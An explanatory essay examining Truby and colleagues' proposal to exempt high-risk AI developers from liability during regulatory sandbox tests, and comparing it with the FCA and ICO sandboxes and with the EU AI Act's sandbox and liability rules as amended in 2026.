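# Truby and colleagues' sandbox proposal for high-risk AI

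## Sandboxes, liability and the EU's plans in 2021

*A Sandbox Approach to Regulating High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Applications* is an article by Jon Truby, Rafael Brown, Imad Ibrahim and Oriol Caudevilla Parellada, published in the European Journal of Risk Regulation online in November 2021 and in print in 2022. The authors argue that developers of high-risk artificial intelligence (AI) should be able to test their systems under a regulator's supervision, sheltered from liability, before the systems reach the market. They propose this as a complement to strict liability, which would apply once a system is on the market and require compensation for harm even if all due care had been taken. "High-risk" is a legal category in the European Union (EU) for AI whose intended use can seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights, such as software that screens job applicants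 or scores borrowers.

### Where sandboxes come from

A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a regulator supervises a time-limited test of a new product, sometimes with some rules relaxed. In *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern (2025) credits the idea to Mark Walport, then the British government's chief scientific adviser, who modelled it on clinical trials of medicines. The Treasury asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms in the UK, whether something similar could work in finance. The FCA replied with a feasibility report, *Regulatory sandbox* (November 2015), in which it promised a "safe space" for testing "without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences". The sandbox opened in 2016.

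One of the FCA's examples was automated investment advice. A firm would open its advice platform to a limited number of consumers, and human advisers would check each recommendation before any money moved. The firm would learn how people used the platform and how its algorithm's advice compared with a professional's, and a bad recommendation would do little damage. To run a test, a firm applied to the FCA and had to show that its product was new, could benefit consumers and needed a sandbox. It then agreed the limits of the test, the safeguards and the reporting with the FCA, ran the test, and submitted a final report. After the FCA reviewed the report, the firm decided whether to offer the product outside the sandbox.

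The FCA justified its sandbox by arguing that uncertainty about how a regulator will treat a new product delays the launch and makes investors pay less for a share in the firm. It cited estimates that this uncertainty could lengthen the time to market by about a third and cut a company's valuation by about 15%. Both figures came from medical industries, so they were at best a rough guide to finance.

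Other regulators copied the model quickly. By 2024 Ahern knew of financial sandboxes in 19 EU countries. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, Marcelin's briefing for the European Parliament's research service, mentions others in transport, energy, telecommunications and health.

### Advice, penalties and compensation

Sandboxes differ in what they give the firms inside them. A sandbox can offer advice on what the law requires. It can also offer relief from regulatory penalties, where the regulator agrees to waive a rule or not to punish conduct during the test. A third kind of sandbox could give relief from compensation claims, so that anyone the test harms cannot recover damages from the firm. The dispute over the paper by Truby and colleagues is about this last kind of relief.

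FCA staff could write individual guidance on how the rules applied to a particular test, and a firm that followed the guidance could be certain that the FCA would not act against it. The FCA could go further with a "no enforcement action letter", promising to take no action over the test as long as the firm kept to the agreed conditions, though it thought it should keep the right to close the trial. Where a test would plainly break a rule, the FCA could waive or modify the rule for that firm, but only if the rule was its own and not a requirement of EU law, which then bound the UK. Ahern reports that commentators on financial regulation disagree about whether a sandbox should relax rules at all, and some regulators refuse to do it.

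The FCA pointed out that its letters covered only its own enforcement and did not change a firm's liability to its customers. This limit makes sense because a regulator can promise how it will use its own powers, but a claim for damages belongs to the injured person, and removing it generally requires legislation. If anything, the FCA leaned towards more protection for customers during a test. One safeguard it considered would have required firms to compensate customers for every loss, including investment losses, and to prove in advance that they had the capital to do so. It preferred to decide the safeguards case by case.

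In practice, shielding firms from penalties can make it somewhat harder for customers to win compensation, even when a sandbox formally leaves liability unchanged. The FCA noted that waivers, and even its letters and guidance, might hamper civil claims for breach of statutory duty. Such a claim requires the firm to have broken a rule. If the regulator has waived that rule for the length of the test, the customer can't sue for a breach of it and must rely on general law such as negligence or misrepresentation.

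### Strict and fault-based liability

Suppose a delivery robot steered by a machine-learning system knocks down a pedestrian, who breaks a wrist. Under fault-based liability, the company running the robot must pay only if it failed to take due care. The pedestrian normally has to prove that failure, such as a skipped software update, and prove that it caused the collision. If the company took due care, the pedestrian bears the loss. Under strict liability, the pedestrian has to show only that the robot caused the injury, and the company pays however careful it was. Many countries already apply strict liability to cars, hazardous activities and animals.

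Opaque AI makes the fault-based claim hard to win because the pedestrian struggles to prove both fault and causation. In a conventional program, an expert can often trace an error to a line that a programmer wrote. A machine-learning system derives its behaviour from data, and even its developers may be unable to explain why it turned left when it should have stopped. Several companies may also be involved, with one training the model, another supplying the data and a third running the robot. The European Parliament warned in the recitals to its 2020 resolution on AI liability that it could be extremely expensive or even impossible to establish who controlled the risk, or which code, input or data caused the harm.

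Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but the victim must still show that the system caused the harm. That is easy enough when a robot breaks someone's wrist. It is harder for a rejected borrower, who would have to show that the credit-scoring software, and not a thin credit history, was the reason they were refused the loan.

Developers cannot predict their liability costs if they cannot predict how their systems will behave. Truby and his co-authors argue that strict liability for hard-to-test "black box" AI would amount to a ban on developing it, according to *Creating a Safe Testing Space for High-Risk AI* (2023), The Regulatory Review's summary of their paper. According to the summary, their sandbox would postpone the question of liability until a system had passed its tests.

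### Parliament's resolution of October 2020

Truby and colleagues had two EU texts to consider, which came from different institutions and dealt with different problems. The earlier was *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, a resolution about who should pay after AI has caused harm. The European Parliament adopted it on 20 October 2020 by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, but it was not law. Parliament cannot table most EU legislation itself, so it asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose a regulation and attached a complete draft.

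Article 4 of that draft would have made the operator of a high-risk AI system strictly liable for any harm the system caused. Operators could not have defended themselves by showing they had been diligent or by arguing that the system had acted autonomously. The only defence would have been force majeure, an extraordinary event beyond anyone's control. Operators would also have had to carry liability insurance, as car owners do. Parliament made this comparison itself, on the grounds that both control a source of danger to other people.

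An "operator" could be either frontend or backend. A frontend operator, like the robot company in the example, has some control over the risk and also benefits from running the system. A backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and supplies data and essential support, so the developer will often be one. For claims against the makers of defective products, Parliament relied mainly on the Product Liability Directive of 1985, which it wanted the Commission to update.

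The new liability rules would have capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and at €1 million for damage to property or for serious immaterial harm that led to a provable economic loss. If one incident hurt several people and their claims together exceeded the cap, each would have received proportionately less. For AI outside the high-risk list, Parliament kept fault-based liability, but the law would have presumed the operator to be at fault unless the operator proved that it had taken due care.

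Parliament recognised that all this could hinder innovation. Insurers set premiums from past claims, and there were hardly any for autonomous AI. Members worried that premiums would become prohibitively high, but they rejected a publicly funded EU compensation scheme as the way to fill gaps in cover. Instead, they asked the Commission to work with the insurance industry on affordable policies. They also recommended regulatory sandboxes, experiments and pilots to find proportionate rules for particular sectors. The passage on sandboxes did not mention any exemption from liability, and Parliament wanted victims to be able to bring claims throughout a system's lifecycle, which on a natural reading includes testing.

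### The Commission's draft of April 2021

Six months later the European Commission published its proposal for an AI Act. The 2021 draft was a product-safety law that set out what a provider (the firm that develops an AI system and markets it under its own name) must do before selling the system. It created no new right to compensation; the Commission left liability to separate initiatives.

A provider's duties under the draft depended on the level of risk. There are three levels in the Commission's explanatory memorandum, which groups low and minimal risk together. The usual count is four, because the draft placed disclosure duties on some systems that were not otherwise high-risk.

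| Level of risk | Examples | What the 2021 draft required |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Harmful subliminal manipulation; social scoring by public authorities | A ban |
| High | Safety components of products such as medical devices; listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring | Product requirements and a check before market entry |
| Limited | Chatbots, emotion recognition, deepfakes | Telling people that they are dealing with AI or AI-made content |
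| Minimal | Most other AI | No new duties; voluntary codes of conduct |

The requirements for high-risk systems covered data quality, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and security. A conformity assessment would have to establish that a system met them before it entered the market. An outside body would assess AI used as a safety component in products already subject to outside checks. Providers would assess their own systems for most of the other listed uses, but not for remote biometric identification. The Commission justified self-assessment partly by the shortage of people who knew how to audit AI.

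The Commission and Parliament therefore defined "high-risk" differently in the two texts. The Commission classified a system by its intended purpose. Parliament looked for autonomous systems that could harm people at random and beyond what anyone could reasonably expect, and gave the example of people on a public square, as opposed to a patient who has agreed to surgery. A hiring tool was high-risk under the Commission's draft but would not necessarily have been on Parliament's list. If it was not listed, its operator would ordinarily have faced only fault-based liability.

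Articles 53 to 55 of the Act dealt with sandboxes. Article 53 allowed national authorities, or the EU's data protection supervisor, to run controlled environments in which firms could develop and test innovative AI for a limited time. Firms would follow an agreed plan under direct supervision, with the aim of complying with the Act. Article 54 let participants reuse personal data collected for another purpose, provided that the project served certain public interests, such as public health or the environment, and that the processing led to no decisions about the people concerned. Article 55 provided help for small firms.

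The Commission official Yordanka Ivanova presented these articles in June 2021 in *Regulatory sandboxes in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), and said there would be "no derogation from the AI requirements". Participants would get supervision and guidance, but very little relief from penalties. Data protection authorities would have to consider a participant's conduct when deciding whether to fine it. If a test revealed significant risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, the participant would have to reduce them immediately, or the test would stop until it had done so.

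Under Article 53(4) of the Commission's proposal, sandbox participants remained liable to third parties for harm from the experiment under the applicable liability law. In 2021 that mostly meant national fault-based rules and the Product Liability Directive, but the wording would also have covered later law. If the Commission had granted Parliament's request for strict liability, developers would have been strictly liable even in the sandbox, when they knew least about how their systems behaved.

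Like the draft, Article 57 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, keeps sandbox participants liable for damage to third parties. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) reports that critics still argue this could deter developers from taking part.

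## What Truby and his co-authors propose

In *A Sandbox Approach to Regulating High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Truby, Brown and colleagues (2021) objected to the rule, then still a draft, that developers stay liable during a sandbox test. They wanted liability to begin only at market entry.

### Why they want liability to wait

A start-up that has built the delivery robot from the earlier example and wants to try it on real pavements does not yet know how often the robot will hit someone, however careful the company is. It therefore cannot tell what strict liability would cost or whether the robot will ever make money. Truby and his co-authors expect strict liability to deter small firms most, because a start-up with one product may not survive a bad guess that a large company could.

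They draw on two legal writers. Yavar Bathaee, an American lawyer, argued in 2018 that the usual legal tests of intent and causation fail for "black box" AI because nobody can reconstruct why the system acted as it did. He rejected strict liability because he thought it would stifle innovation and keep smaller firms out of the market. He preferred a sliding scale, with courts relaxing the tests for AI systems that are opaque or unsupervised and applying them normally to systems that people can understand and supervise.

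Herbert Zech, a German law professor, treats liability mainly as an incentive to control risk. The incentive works only on someone who can control the risk, and where nobody can identify that person, he suggests that social insurance might be used instead. Zech's reasoning helps explain why Truby and his co-authors would change the liability rules when a system enters the market. A developer that has finished testing knows more about its system's faults and can do more about them, so strict liability gives it an incentive it can act on.

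Truby and his co-authors argue that the start-up cannot simply rely on insurance, which they say does not cover risks nobody can foresee and does nothing to encourage experiment. Parliament had already conceded part of this in its resolution, when it noted that insurers had few past claims to work from.

Supervised testing could supply some of the missing information. The developer finds faults while only a few robots are on the street, and the regulator sees how the technology behaves before having to rule on it. According to The Regulatory Review's summary of the paper, direct contact between the developer and regulator also speeds up the trials. A developer can use its robot's record in the sandbox to estimate what strict liability will cost, and an insurer may be willing to quote a price.

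### What the 17% figure measures

Truby and his co-authors also cite an estimate that the cost of regulation is about 17% of investment in AI. The estimate comes from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which Renda, Arroyo and colleagues wrote for the European Commission. They used an average AI product that cost €170,000 to develop. For each of five planned requirements (training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy), they listed the tasks a firm would have to do and estimated how long each would take.

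The labour came to about 343 hours a year, or €10,977 at €32 an hour. Extra data, security testing and a fifth of one employee's time brought the total to €29,277 a year, or 17.2% of €170,000. Robustness and accuracy cost the most, at €10,733.

The €29,277 total includes no liability costs, such as damages or insurance premiums. Renda and colleagues also left out the cost of outside legal advice, which they defined as excluding litigation. A later UK government report on the economics of AI regulation also noted that they had calculated only compliance costs. A developer exempted by law from every claim for damages would still have paid the full amount.

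The figure is also easy to misuse as a measure of compliance costs. The Centre for Data Innovation, a think tank, applied it to all European spending on AI and estimated a cost of more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS, the research institute that led the study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be a tenth of the total, and in full only to firms that were not already meeting any of the requirements. After Renda and colleagues allowed for work that firms would do anyway, the cost per product in 2025 fell to €18,629, or 11%.

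Renda and colleagues put conformity assessment at roughly another 13.5% of investment, and a firm without a quality management system might also have to spend up to €330,000 to set one up. Some interviewees said they might stay out of regulated AI to avoid the expense, though the researchers expected only a moderate effect on the survival of small firms. This supports the worry about small firms, but it is an argument for helping them with compliance. The 17% does not measure what liability costs developers, which is the figure Truby and his co-authors needed.

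### Their objections to the Commission's draft

Truby and his co-authors had three complaints about the sandboxes in the 2021 draft. They objected most directly to Article 53(4), which kept developers liable while they were in a sandbox. A developer who accepted a regulator's supervision would still have faced the same claims for damages as one outside the sandbox.

They also worried that a system that had been through a sandbox might seem safer than it was. A short test can easily miss a rare harm. Suppose a robot injures someone once in every 100,000 trips on average. A sandbox test of 1,000 trips has about a 1% chance of producing an injury, so the robot will almost certainly pass. A fleet that then makes 100,000 trips a month will injure about one person a month. Software makes the problem worse because nobody can test it in every situation it might encounter. Specialists in product certification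 told Renda and colleagues that exhaustive testing of software was very costly and difficult, if not impossible.

The same arithmetic is a problem for Truby and his co-authors' own plan. They want liability to begin after "successful" testing, so someone has to decide what counts as success. A short test finds the frequent faults but misses the rare ones, and an insurer may care more about a rare fault that kills people than a common one that damages parcels. The developer would leave the sandbox with a better estimate of its liability, but that estimate could still be badly wrong about the largest claims.

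Their remaining complaint was that sandboxes could vary by country. The draft allowed national authorities to set them up but did not require it. Slides from the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate legislation, show a system of national sandboxes with some coordination at EU level and possible cross-border ones. A start-up in a country without a sandbox might have had nowhere to test, and two start-ups with the same product might have faced different conditions in different countries.

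Truby and his co-authors therefore asked for a single EU framework. Chapter VI of the EU AI Act, *Measures in Support of Innovation*, now requires every member state to have at least one sandbox, which addresses the complaint that sandboxes were optional. The EU has since provided for a sandbox of its own.

An EU framework would be more necessary for exempting developers from liability than for giving them ordinary advice. Much of the law on compensation is national, so a regulator in one country could not promise a developer that courts in another would reject a victim's claim. EU legislators would have to override or harmonise those laws for the length of a test, which is a much bigger step than asking 27 authorities to run similar programmes.

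Truby and his co-authors also recognised the difficulty of adapting a sandbox to a changing market while giving firms enough certainty to plan. The Regulatory Review lists this among the benefits of their scheme, but in the paper they present it as a problem the scheme has to solve.

### Weaker forms of relief

Besides a full exemption, Truby and his co-authors also suggest fault-based liability inside the sandbox, with strict liability afterwards. A pedestrian hit during a test could then claim compensation if the developer had been careless, and a court could judge the developer's conduct against the test plan agreed with the regulator. But fault is hard to prove when the AI is opaque, so in practice this option could come close to a full exemption. A presumption of fault, like the one Parliament wanted for AI outside its high-risk list, would avoid this problem.

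Truby and his co-authors also suggest putting a system in a lower risk class while it is being tested. The effect would depend on whose classes apply. In the Commission's draft, the class determined what a provider had to do before selling a product, so a lower class would have reduced the provider's paperwork but not its exposure to damages. In Parliament's text, a lower class would have moved the operator from strict liability to presumed fault.

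They also consider waiting for test results before deciding whether a system is high-risk. This has some appeal, since regulators would be judging evidence about the actual product. But it fits badly with the Commission's approach, which classified systems by their intended purpose. Under the draft, a hiring tool was high-risk because it decides who gets a job, even if its test results were excellent.

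The other two suggestions are less developed. One is to write separate liability rules for the sandbox, which could mean anything from a cap on damages to a compensation fund. The other is to exclude certain technologies, which lawmakers would have to choose before any test had shown how they behave.

Fault-based liability is the easiest of the five to defend, particularly if the developer has to prove that it took care. Careful firms would not have to pay for accidents they could not have prevented, which is the burden Truby and his co-authors complain about, and victims of careless firms would still have a claim.

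### The Information Commissioner's sandbox

Truby and his co-authors concede that their approach draws on examples from financial technology and may need more research before regulators apply it widely to AI. Their case study, though, is a data protection sandbox run by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The ICO opened it to applicants in March 2019 and chose ten of the 65 for a trial phase. Each had to show that its product used personal data in a new way, would benefit the public and fell into a grey area of the law. Nine had finished by March 2021, according to the ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox beta review* (2021).

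One of the ten was the drug company Novartis, which wanted patients to report their symptoms from home by talking to a digital assistant. Doctors would also have been able to retrieve the answers by voice. The ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2021) on the project mostly describes legal advice. ICO staff explained, for instance, that software processes biometric data if it analyses the characteristics of someone's voice, but not if it only extracts the words.

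Some of the advice concerned the product's design. Novartis and the ICO discussed whether the software could automatically cancel a patient's follow-up appointment if the answers showed a marked improvement. They concluded that automatic cancellation could significantly affect the patient and that a clinician should review the data and decide, perhaps after an alert from the software. Such a discussion can prevent harm before anyone needs compensation, and it is good evidence for the claim that supervised development reveals risks.

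The voice feature did not reach patients during the project. The pandemic made remote monitoring urgent before the technical work was ready, so Novartis launched a version in which people typed. The ICO also concluded that Novartis would have no formal data protection role once the health service was using the product, because the company would have no access to patients' data.

According to the ICO's list of past participants, the Greater London Authority brought SafeStats, an existing data platform it wanted to improve. The Authority says SafeStats collects records of crime, disorder and safety incidents from various sources and makes them available to authorised users through a website. London's Violence Reduction Unit hoped to combine health, social and crime data to find ways to intervene early. The difficult questions were about how to share sensitive records lawfully, and they are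 very different from those raised by a robot that might run someone over.

GovTech Review's *UK's ICO selects participants for Sandbox beta* reported that the ICO gave participants a statement of "comfort from enforcement", under which an accidental breach of data protection law during development would not immediately lead to regulatory action. Like the FCA's letters, the statement left people free to claim compensation, which UK data protection law allows when a breach harms them.

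The ICO warned that speech recognition in the Novartis project might work poorly with some dialects and languages, record the wrong health information and so lead to inappropriate treatment. If a patient had been harmed as a result, a promise from the data protection regulator would not have stopped a negligence claim.

The case study therefore supports only part of the argument. It shows a regulator learning from its sandbox. Several participants had assumed that encrypting or scrambling personal data made it anonymous, and the sandbox team reported the misunderstanding to colleagues so that new guidance could correct it. Participants also reported satisfaction levels of 90% in the ICO's own surveys, but they were a small, selected group who had received free expert advice, and half of them were public bodies or large companies such as Novartis and Heathrow Airport. They joined even though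 they could still be sued for damages, which if anything suggests that advice and some reassurance about penalties can be enough to attract participants, at least where the main danger is misuse of data. The sandbox was still running as a free support service in March 2026, when the ICO published its *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2026) on a project by the Cancer Awareness Trust.

### Loose ends

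Truby and his co-authors write that a sandbox must not become a shield from liability, yet they also ask for an exemption from liability inside it. The two statements are compatible if the authors mean that passing a test should not protect a firm later, since strict liability would apply from market entry. But the exemption would still shield the firm if the robot broke a pedestrian's wrist during the test, and the authors do not say who would pay for the injury instead.

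Truby and his co-authors are also unsure what liability rule they want an exemption from. They describe the 2021 draft as imposing strict liability but concede elsewhere that this is unclear. Their doubt was justified, because the European Commission had left the matter to whatever liability law applied, which in 2021 was largely fault-based. Only Parliament had asked for strict liability.

The case for an exemption is weaker than Truby and his co-authors acknowledge. An exemption from fault-based liability would mainly help careless developers, although it would also spare careful ones the cost of defending themselves. The argument about unforeseeable harm works only where strict liability already applies or legislators are about to introduce it.

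Truby and his co-authors also do not say that developers must enter the sandbox. If entry is voluntary, a firm can skip the tests, go straight to market and accept strict liability from the first day. The exemption gives firms a reason to enter, but a developer that suspects its product is dangerous has a reason to keep it away from the regulator. Small firms may also struggle to take part. The Regulatory Review reports doubts about whether they have the legal expertise to apply to a sandbox and cope with the supervision. Those doubts concern the AI Act's sandboxes, but the paper's scheme would also involve an application and supervision. Large companies could end up using an exemption that Truby and his co-authors justified by the needs of small ones.

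## What the EU AI Act does instead

EU legislators decided to keep developers liable during sandbox tests. Under the AI Act, a provider of high-risk AI must meet binding requirements and complete a conformity assessment before selling its system, even if it has taken part in a sandbox. Sandboxes are voluntary and help providers meet the requirements.

Ahern traces this to a difference between AI and finance. Financial regulators opened sandboxes because their existing rules did not fit the new products. The EU wrote the AI Act specifically for AI, so the Act's sandboxes help firms apply the rules and do not suspend them. Ahern finds the distinction defensible but notes that the EU applies it inconsistently, since its proposed sandboxes for medicines could run under temporary, adapted rules.

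No public authority licenses high-risk AI under the Act. As in the 2021 draft, providers assess most of the listed systems themselves, including hiring tools, and only some systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body. The easiest way to comply is to follow harmonised standards, technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A system that follows them has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it meets the requirements those standards cover.

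The standards bodies, however, missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. They have since published one standard, on quality management. Until they publish the others, a sandbox is one of the few places where a provider can find out how an authority interprets the requirements.

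Partly because of this delay, the European Parliament and Council amended the Act in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The requirements will now apply to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

### From application to exit report

Suppose a start-up has built software that ranks job applicants and wants to try it in a national sandbox. Article 58 requires the authority to select participants by fair and transparent criteria and to answer the start-up within three months. Small firms can take part for free, according to The Regulatory Review. Ahern cites OECD advice that sandboxes suit products close to market, so the software should be nearly finished rather than an early prototype.

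Once the start-up is admitted, it agrees with the authority on a sandbox plan that sets out the test's aims, methods, timetable and safeguards. If the start-up first runs its software on old job applications and later lets an employer use it on new ones, the Omnibus requires the sandbox plan to include the plan for real-world testing.

During the test, officials explain the requirements and help the start-up look for risks. If the software ranks women lower than equally qualified men, the start-up can retrain it and test again. The data protection authority also takes part, because job applications contain personal data.

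Article 59 keeps the draft's exception for public-interest projects that reuse personal data. A commercial hiring tool would probably not qualify. Ahern adds that even eligible firms may find the conditions burdensome. A separate rule lets the start-up use sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, to find and correct bias if other data would not be sufficient. This rule applies with or without a sandbox.

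As under the draft, the start-up must reduce any significant risk found during the test. The authority can suspend the test, or end it permanently if the risk can't be reduced effectively. It must then inform the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the Act.

When a start-up leaves the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on what it did, the results and what both sides learned. Under Article 57(7), notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take the report "positively into account" to speed up conformity assessment "to a reasonable extent". The report gives no presumption of conformity, so a notified body must still reach its own decision and can ask for more evidence.

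The provider of a hiring tool does the conformity assessment itself, so there is no notified body's review for the sandbox report to speed up. The start-up can still use the report as evidence in its own compliance documents, or show it to an authority that later questions the product. Ahern reports that Luxembourg plans to offer participants an "assurance of compliance" and leave formal certification to notified bodies.

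Truby and his co-authors worried that a sandbox could make a system seem safer than it was. The Act partly addresses this by not granting a presumption of conformity to systems that complete a sandbox, though an exit report could still give customers that impression.

### Fines and damages

Under Article 57(12), sandbox participants remain liable under applicable EU and national law for any damage their experiment causes to third parties. But authorities may not fine them for infringing the AI Act if they keep to the sandbox plan and the terms of participation and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. This protection also covers fines under other laws, such as data protection law, if the authority responsible for that law actively supervised the system in the sandbox and gave guidance on compliance.

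Suppose the hiring software unlawfully rejects older applicants during the test. If the start-up had followed the plan and the guidance, it would not be fined under the AI Act, but the applicants could still sue under discrimination law. If it had let a second employer use the software outside the plan, it could also be fined.

The immunity from AI Act fines may be worth less than it appears. Most of a provider's duties concern systems on the market, and a system in a sandbox has not yet reached it. Ahern finds the Act unclear on whether those duties apply during a test. She thinks the better reading is that they do, since legislators would otherwise have had little reason to rule out fines. Even on that reading, the provider of a hiring tool tested before December 2027 cannot breach the high-risk requirements, because they do not yet apply. For an early participant, immunity from fines under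 data protection law is probably worth more.

### Testing outside a sandbox

A provider can also test a high-risk system on real people outside a sandbox. Under Article 60, the provider must submit a testing plan to the market surveillance authority for approval, although in many cases the plan counts as approved if the authority does not respond within 30 days. The test can last up to six months and can be extended once for up to another six. Participants must normally give informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

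Under Article 60, too, the provider is liable for any damage and has no immunity from fines, but it can work without close official supervision. Ahern expects some well-resourced firms to prefer this to a sandbox. The exemption that Truby and his co-authors propose might persuade those firms to use a sandbox instead.

Article 60 originally covered only the listed uses, such as hiring. The Omnibus extended it to AI in products such as medical devices. A new Article 60a lets member states allow similar tests of AI in vehicles, aircraft and some other transport products, under national frameworks that they must report to the Commission. The consent rules protect people who take part in these tests, but a passer-by who never agreed to take part and is hit by a test vehicle can only claim damages.

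### How the Act compares with the paper

| | Truby and his co-authors | AI Act as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Damages for harm during a test | An exemption, or at least a milder rule, until market entry | Ordinary liability under EU and national law |
| Fines during a test | Their argument is about damages | None under the Act for participants who follow the plan, terms and guidance in good faith |
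| Duty on member states | Objected that sandboxes were optional | At least one sandbox each, alone or jointly, by 2 August 2027 |
| Uniformity | A single EU framework | Common rules, with details to come from the Commission |
| Supervision | By a regulator, before market entry | By national authorities, or by the AI Office for some systems |

The Act draws the same line between fines and compensation as the FCA did in 2015. It does not adopt Truby and colleagues' milder alternatives either. It neither moves a hiring tool to a lower risk class while the provider tests it nor delays the decision on whether the tool is high-risk until the results are in.

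The Act exempts some systems from the high-risk category if they pose no significant risk, even though their use is on the high-risk list. Ahern wants authorities to decide whether a system is high-risk before its provider applies to a sandbox, so that only high-risk systems get places. Truby and his co-authors would have tested the system before making that decision.

### National sandboxes and sandbox shopping

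Ahern used public information to examine how far the 27 member states had got with setting up AI sandboxes by June 2025. Only Spain had one running. Croatia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland were actively preparing one, and Czechia, Hungary, Luxembourg and the Netherlands had said they intended to set one up. Sixteen countries, including France, Germany and Italy, had published no detailed plans, though some may have made more progress than they had disclosed. Her groups add up to 26 because they omit Greece.

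Most of the countries that had started work on an AI sandbox already ran one for finance, which suggests that experience helps. Money and staff also matter, because sandboxes need close supervision and an AI sandbox needs people who understand the technology, product safety and fundamental rights.

Spain adopted its sandbox rules in 2023, before the AI Act became law, and invited applications for a pilot in December 2024. It received 44 applications and admitted 12 systems. Testing began in April 2025. The systems included a credit-risk tool, facial recognition, software that checks job applications, an early warning system for incidents in crowds and an automated telephone service that monitors patients. Officials wanted a varied group so that they could learn about as many sectors as possible. The degree of innovation or technical complexity counted for 20% of the selection score.

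The pilot directly helped only about a quarter of the applicants. Others can benefit from what the authority learned, and Marcelin reports that Spain's AI agency drew on the pilot for the compliance guidelines it published in December 2025. But Article 58 requires authorities to keep up with demand, which will be hard if each sandbox has room for only a dozen systems.

Ahern warns that providers will choose the country with the least demanding sandbox, a practice known as "sandbox arbitrage" or sandbox shopping. The Act encourages this because participation is supposed to have the same legal effects throughout the EU. A start-up could pick a lenient authority, follow its guidance in good faith and then use the exit report in other member states. It would gain less if a notified body had to assess its product independently.

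Her warning is a prediction, since providers had only one sandbox to choose from when she wrote. She bases it on experience in other fields, including the uneven enforcement of EU data protection law. She also accepts that some competition between sandboxes may be healthy. A firm might choose Luxembourg for its planned single point of contact, which does not threaten safety.

Ahern wants national authorities to keep running their own sandboxes and does not argue for a central one. The Commission and the AI Board, where the member states are represented, would make sure that the authorities interpret the Act in the same way. This could satisfy Truby and his co-authors' demand for a single framework if common rules are enough for them, but it would not create a uniform exemption from liability.

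### The changes of 2026

Member states originally had until 2 August 2026 to get a sandbox running. The Omnibus gave them another year, so a country without a sandbox is not in breach until August 2027. The law firm Cuatrecasas reported in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that the text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and would enter into force three days later, which was less than a week before the original deadline.

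It is unclear how many sandboxes are now running. In April 2026 Marcelin reported only Spain's, but took the figure from Ahern's 2025 survey. Finland expected its sandbox rules to be in force by February 2026, so there may well be more by now.

The Omnibus also allows, but does not require, the AI Office to set up an EU-level sandbox. It would take only systems that the AI Office supervises, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model and those that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. Small firms would get priority, but few of them train their own general-purpose models. If the start-up built its hiring software on another company's model, it would normally still have to apply to a national sandbox. The EU-level sandbox would therefore do little for the small developers whom Truby and his co-authors had in mind.

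The Commission's implementing act matters more for uniformity. Its detailed, binding rules must cover who can enter a sandbox, how to apply, the terms of participation and how participants leave. The Commission published a draft in December 2025 and invited comments until 13 January 2026. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2026), commented in March. Marcelin reported in April that the Commission had not yet adopted the act, and it still appeared to be a draft in early December.

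The delay leaves countries to design their sandboxes without knowing the common rules, which could lead to the differences that Ahern worries about. The Commission may also have to revise its draft, because the Omnibus now requires the act to cover governance, including the role of data protection authorities and coordination between countries.

On 9 September 2026, the Commission proposed a Council recommendation on regulatory sandboxes of every kind, alongside its European Innovation Act. In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, the legal scholar Divissenko (2026) acknowledges that the proposal looks like modest, non-binding coordination but sees it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

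Member states have agreed the recommendation, according to *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (The Brussels Times, 4 December 2026). The recommendation asks them to set clear conditions for taking part, make cross-border sandboxes easier and provide for stopping experiments that could cause harm, and it encourages joint guidance on evaluating sandboxes. These common principles go some way towards the uniformity that Truby and his co-authors wanted, but countries don't have to follow them.

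The recommendation is more open to relaxing rules than the AI Act is. The Council noted that sandboxes can include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, and according to The Brussels Times, national conditions could cover participants' liability, among other matters. A country might conclude that it can limit liability in an energy sandbox, for example. The recommendation would not allow it to do the same in an AI Act sandbox, because Article 57(12) is binding and the Omnibus left it unchanged.

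## Who pays for harm, and do sandboxes work?

Most critics of AI sandboxes object to sandboxes in general, not to Truby and colleagues' paper. The Regulatory Review summarised the paper in 2023 without raising objections. In *Who Foots the Bill?*, Tran (2025) cites the paper on sandbox shopping and on the difference between fault-based and strict liability. Tran does not assess the paper's proposed exemption, but does discuss who should compensate people harmed in a test, a question the exemption leaves open.

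### A €100,000 loss during a test

Suppose a start-up has built software that checks photographs of moles for skin cancer, and a hospital tries it on patients in a sandbox. The software classifies a melanoma as harmless. Because a doctor finds the cancer late, the patient needs much longer treatment and loses €100,000, mostly in earnings. The hospital has made no mistake of its own, and the patient has no insurance for lost income. The table shows who would bear the loss.

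| Rule during the test | If the start-up was careless | If the start-up took due care |
|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | The patient | The patient |
| Fault-based liability | The start-up, if the patient can prove fault and causation | The patient |
| The AI Act's rule plus compulsory insurance | The insurer, if the patient can prove what the applicable law requires | The insurer, if liability is strict or the policy covers all harm; otherwise the patient |
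| Tran's state fund | The state, if the patient can prove causation | The state, if the patient can prove causation |

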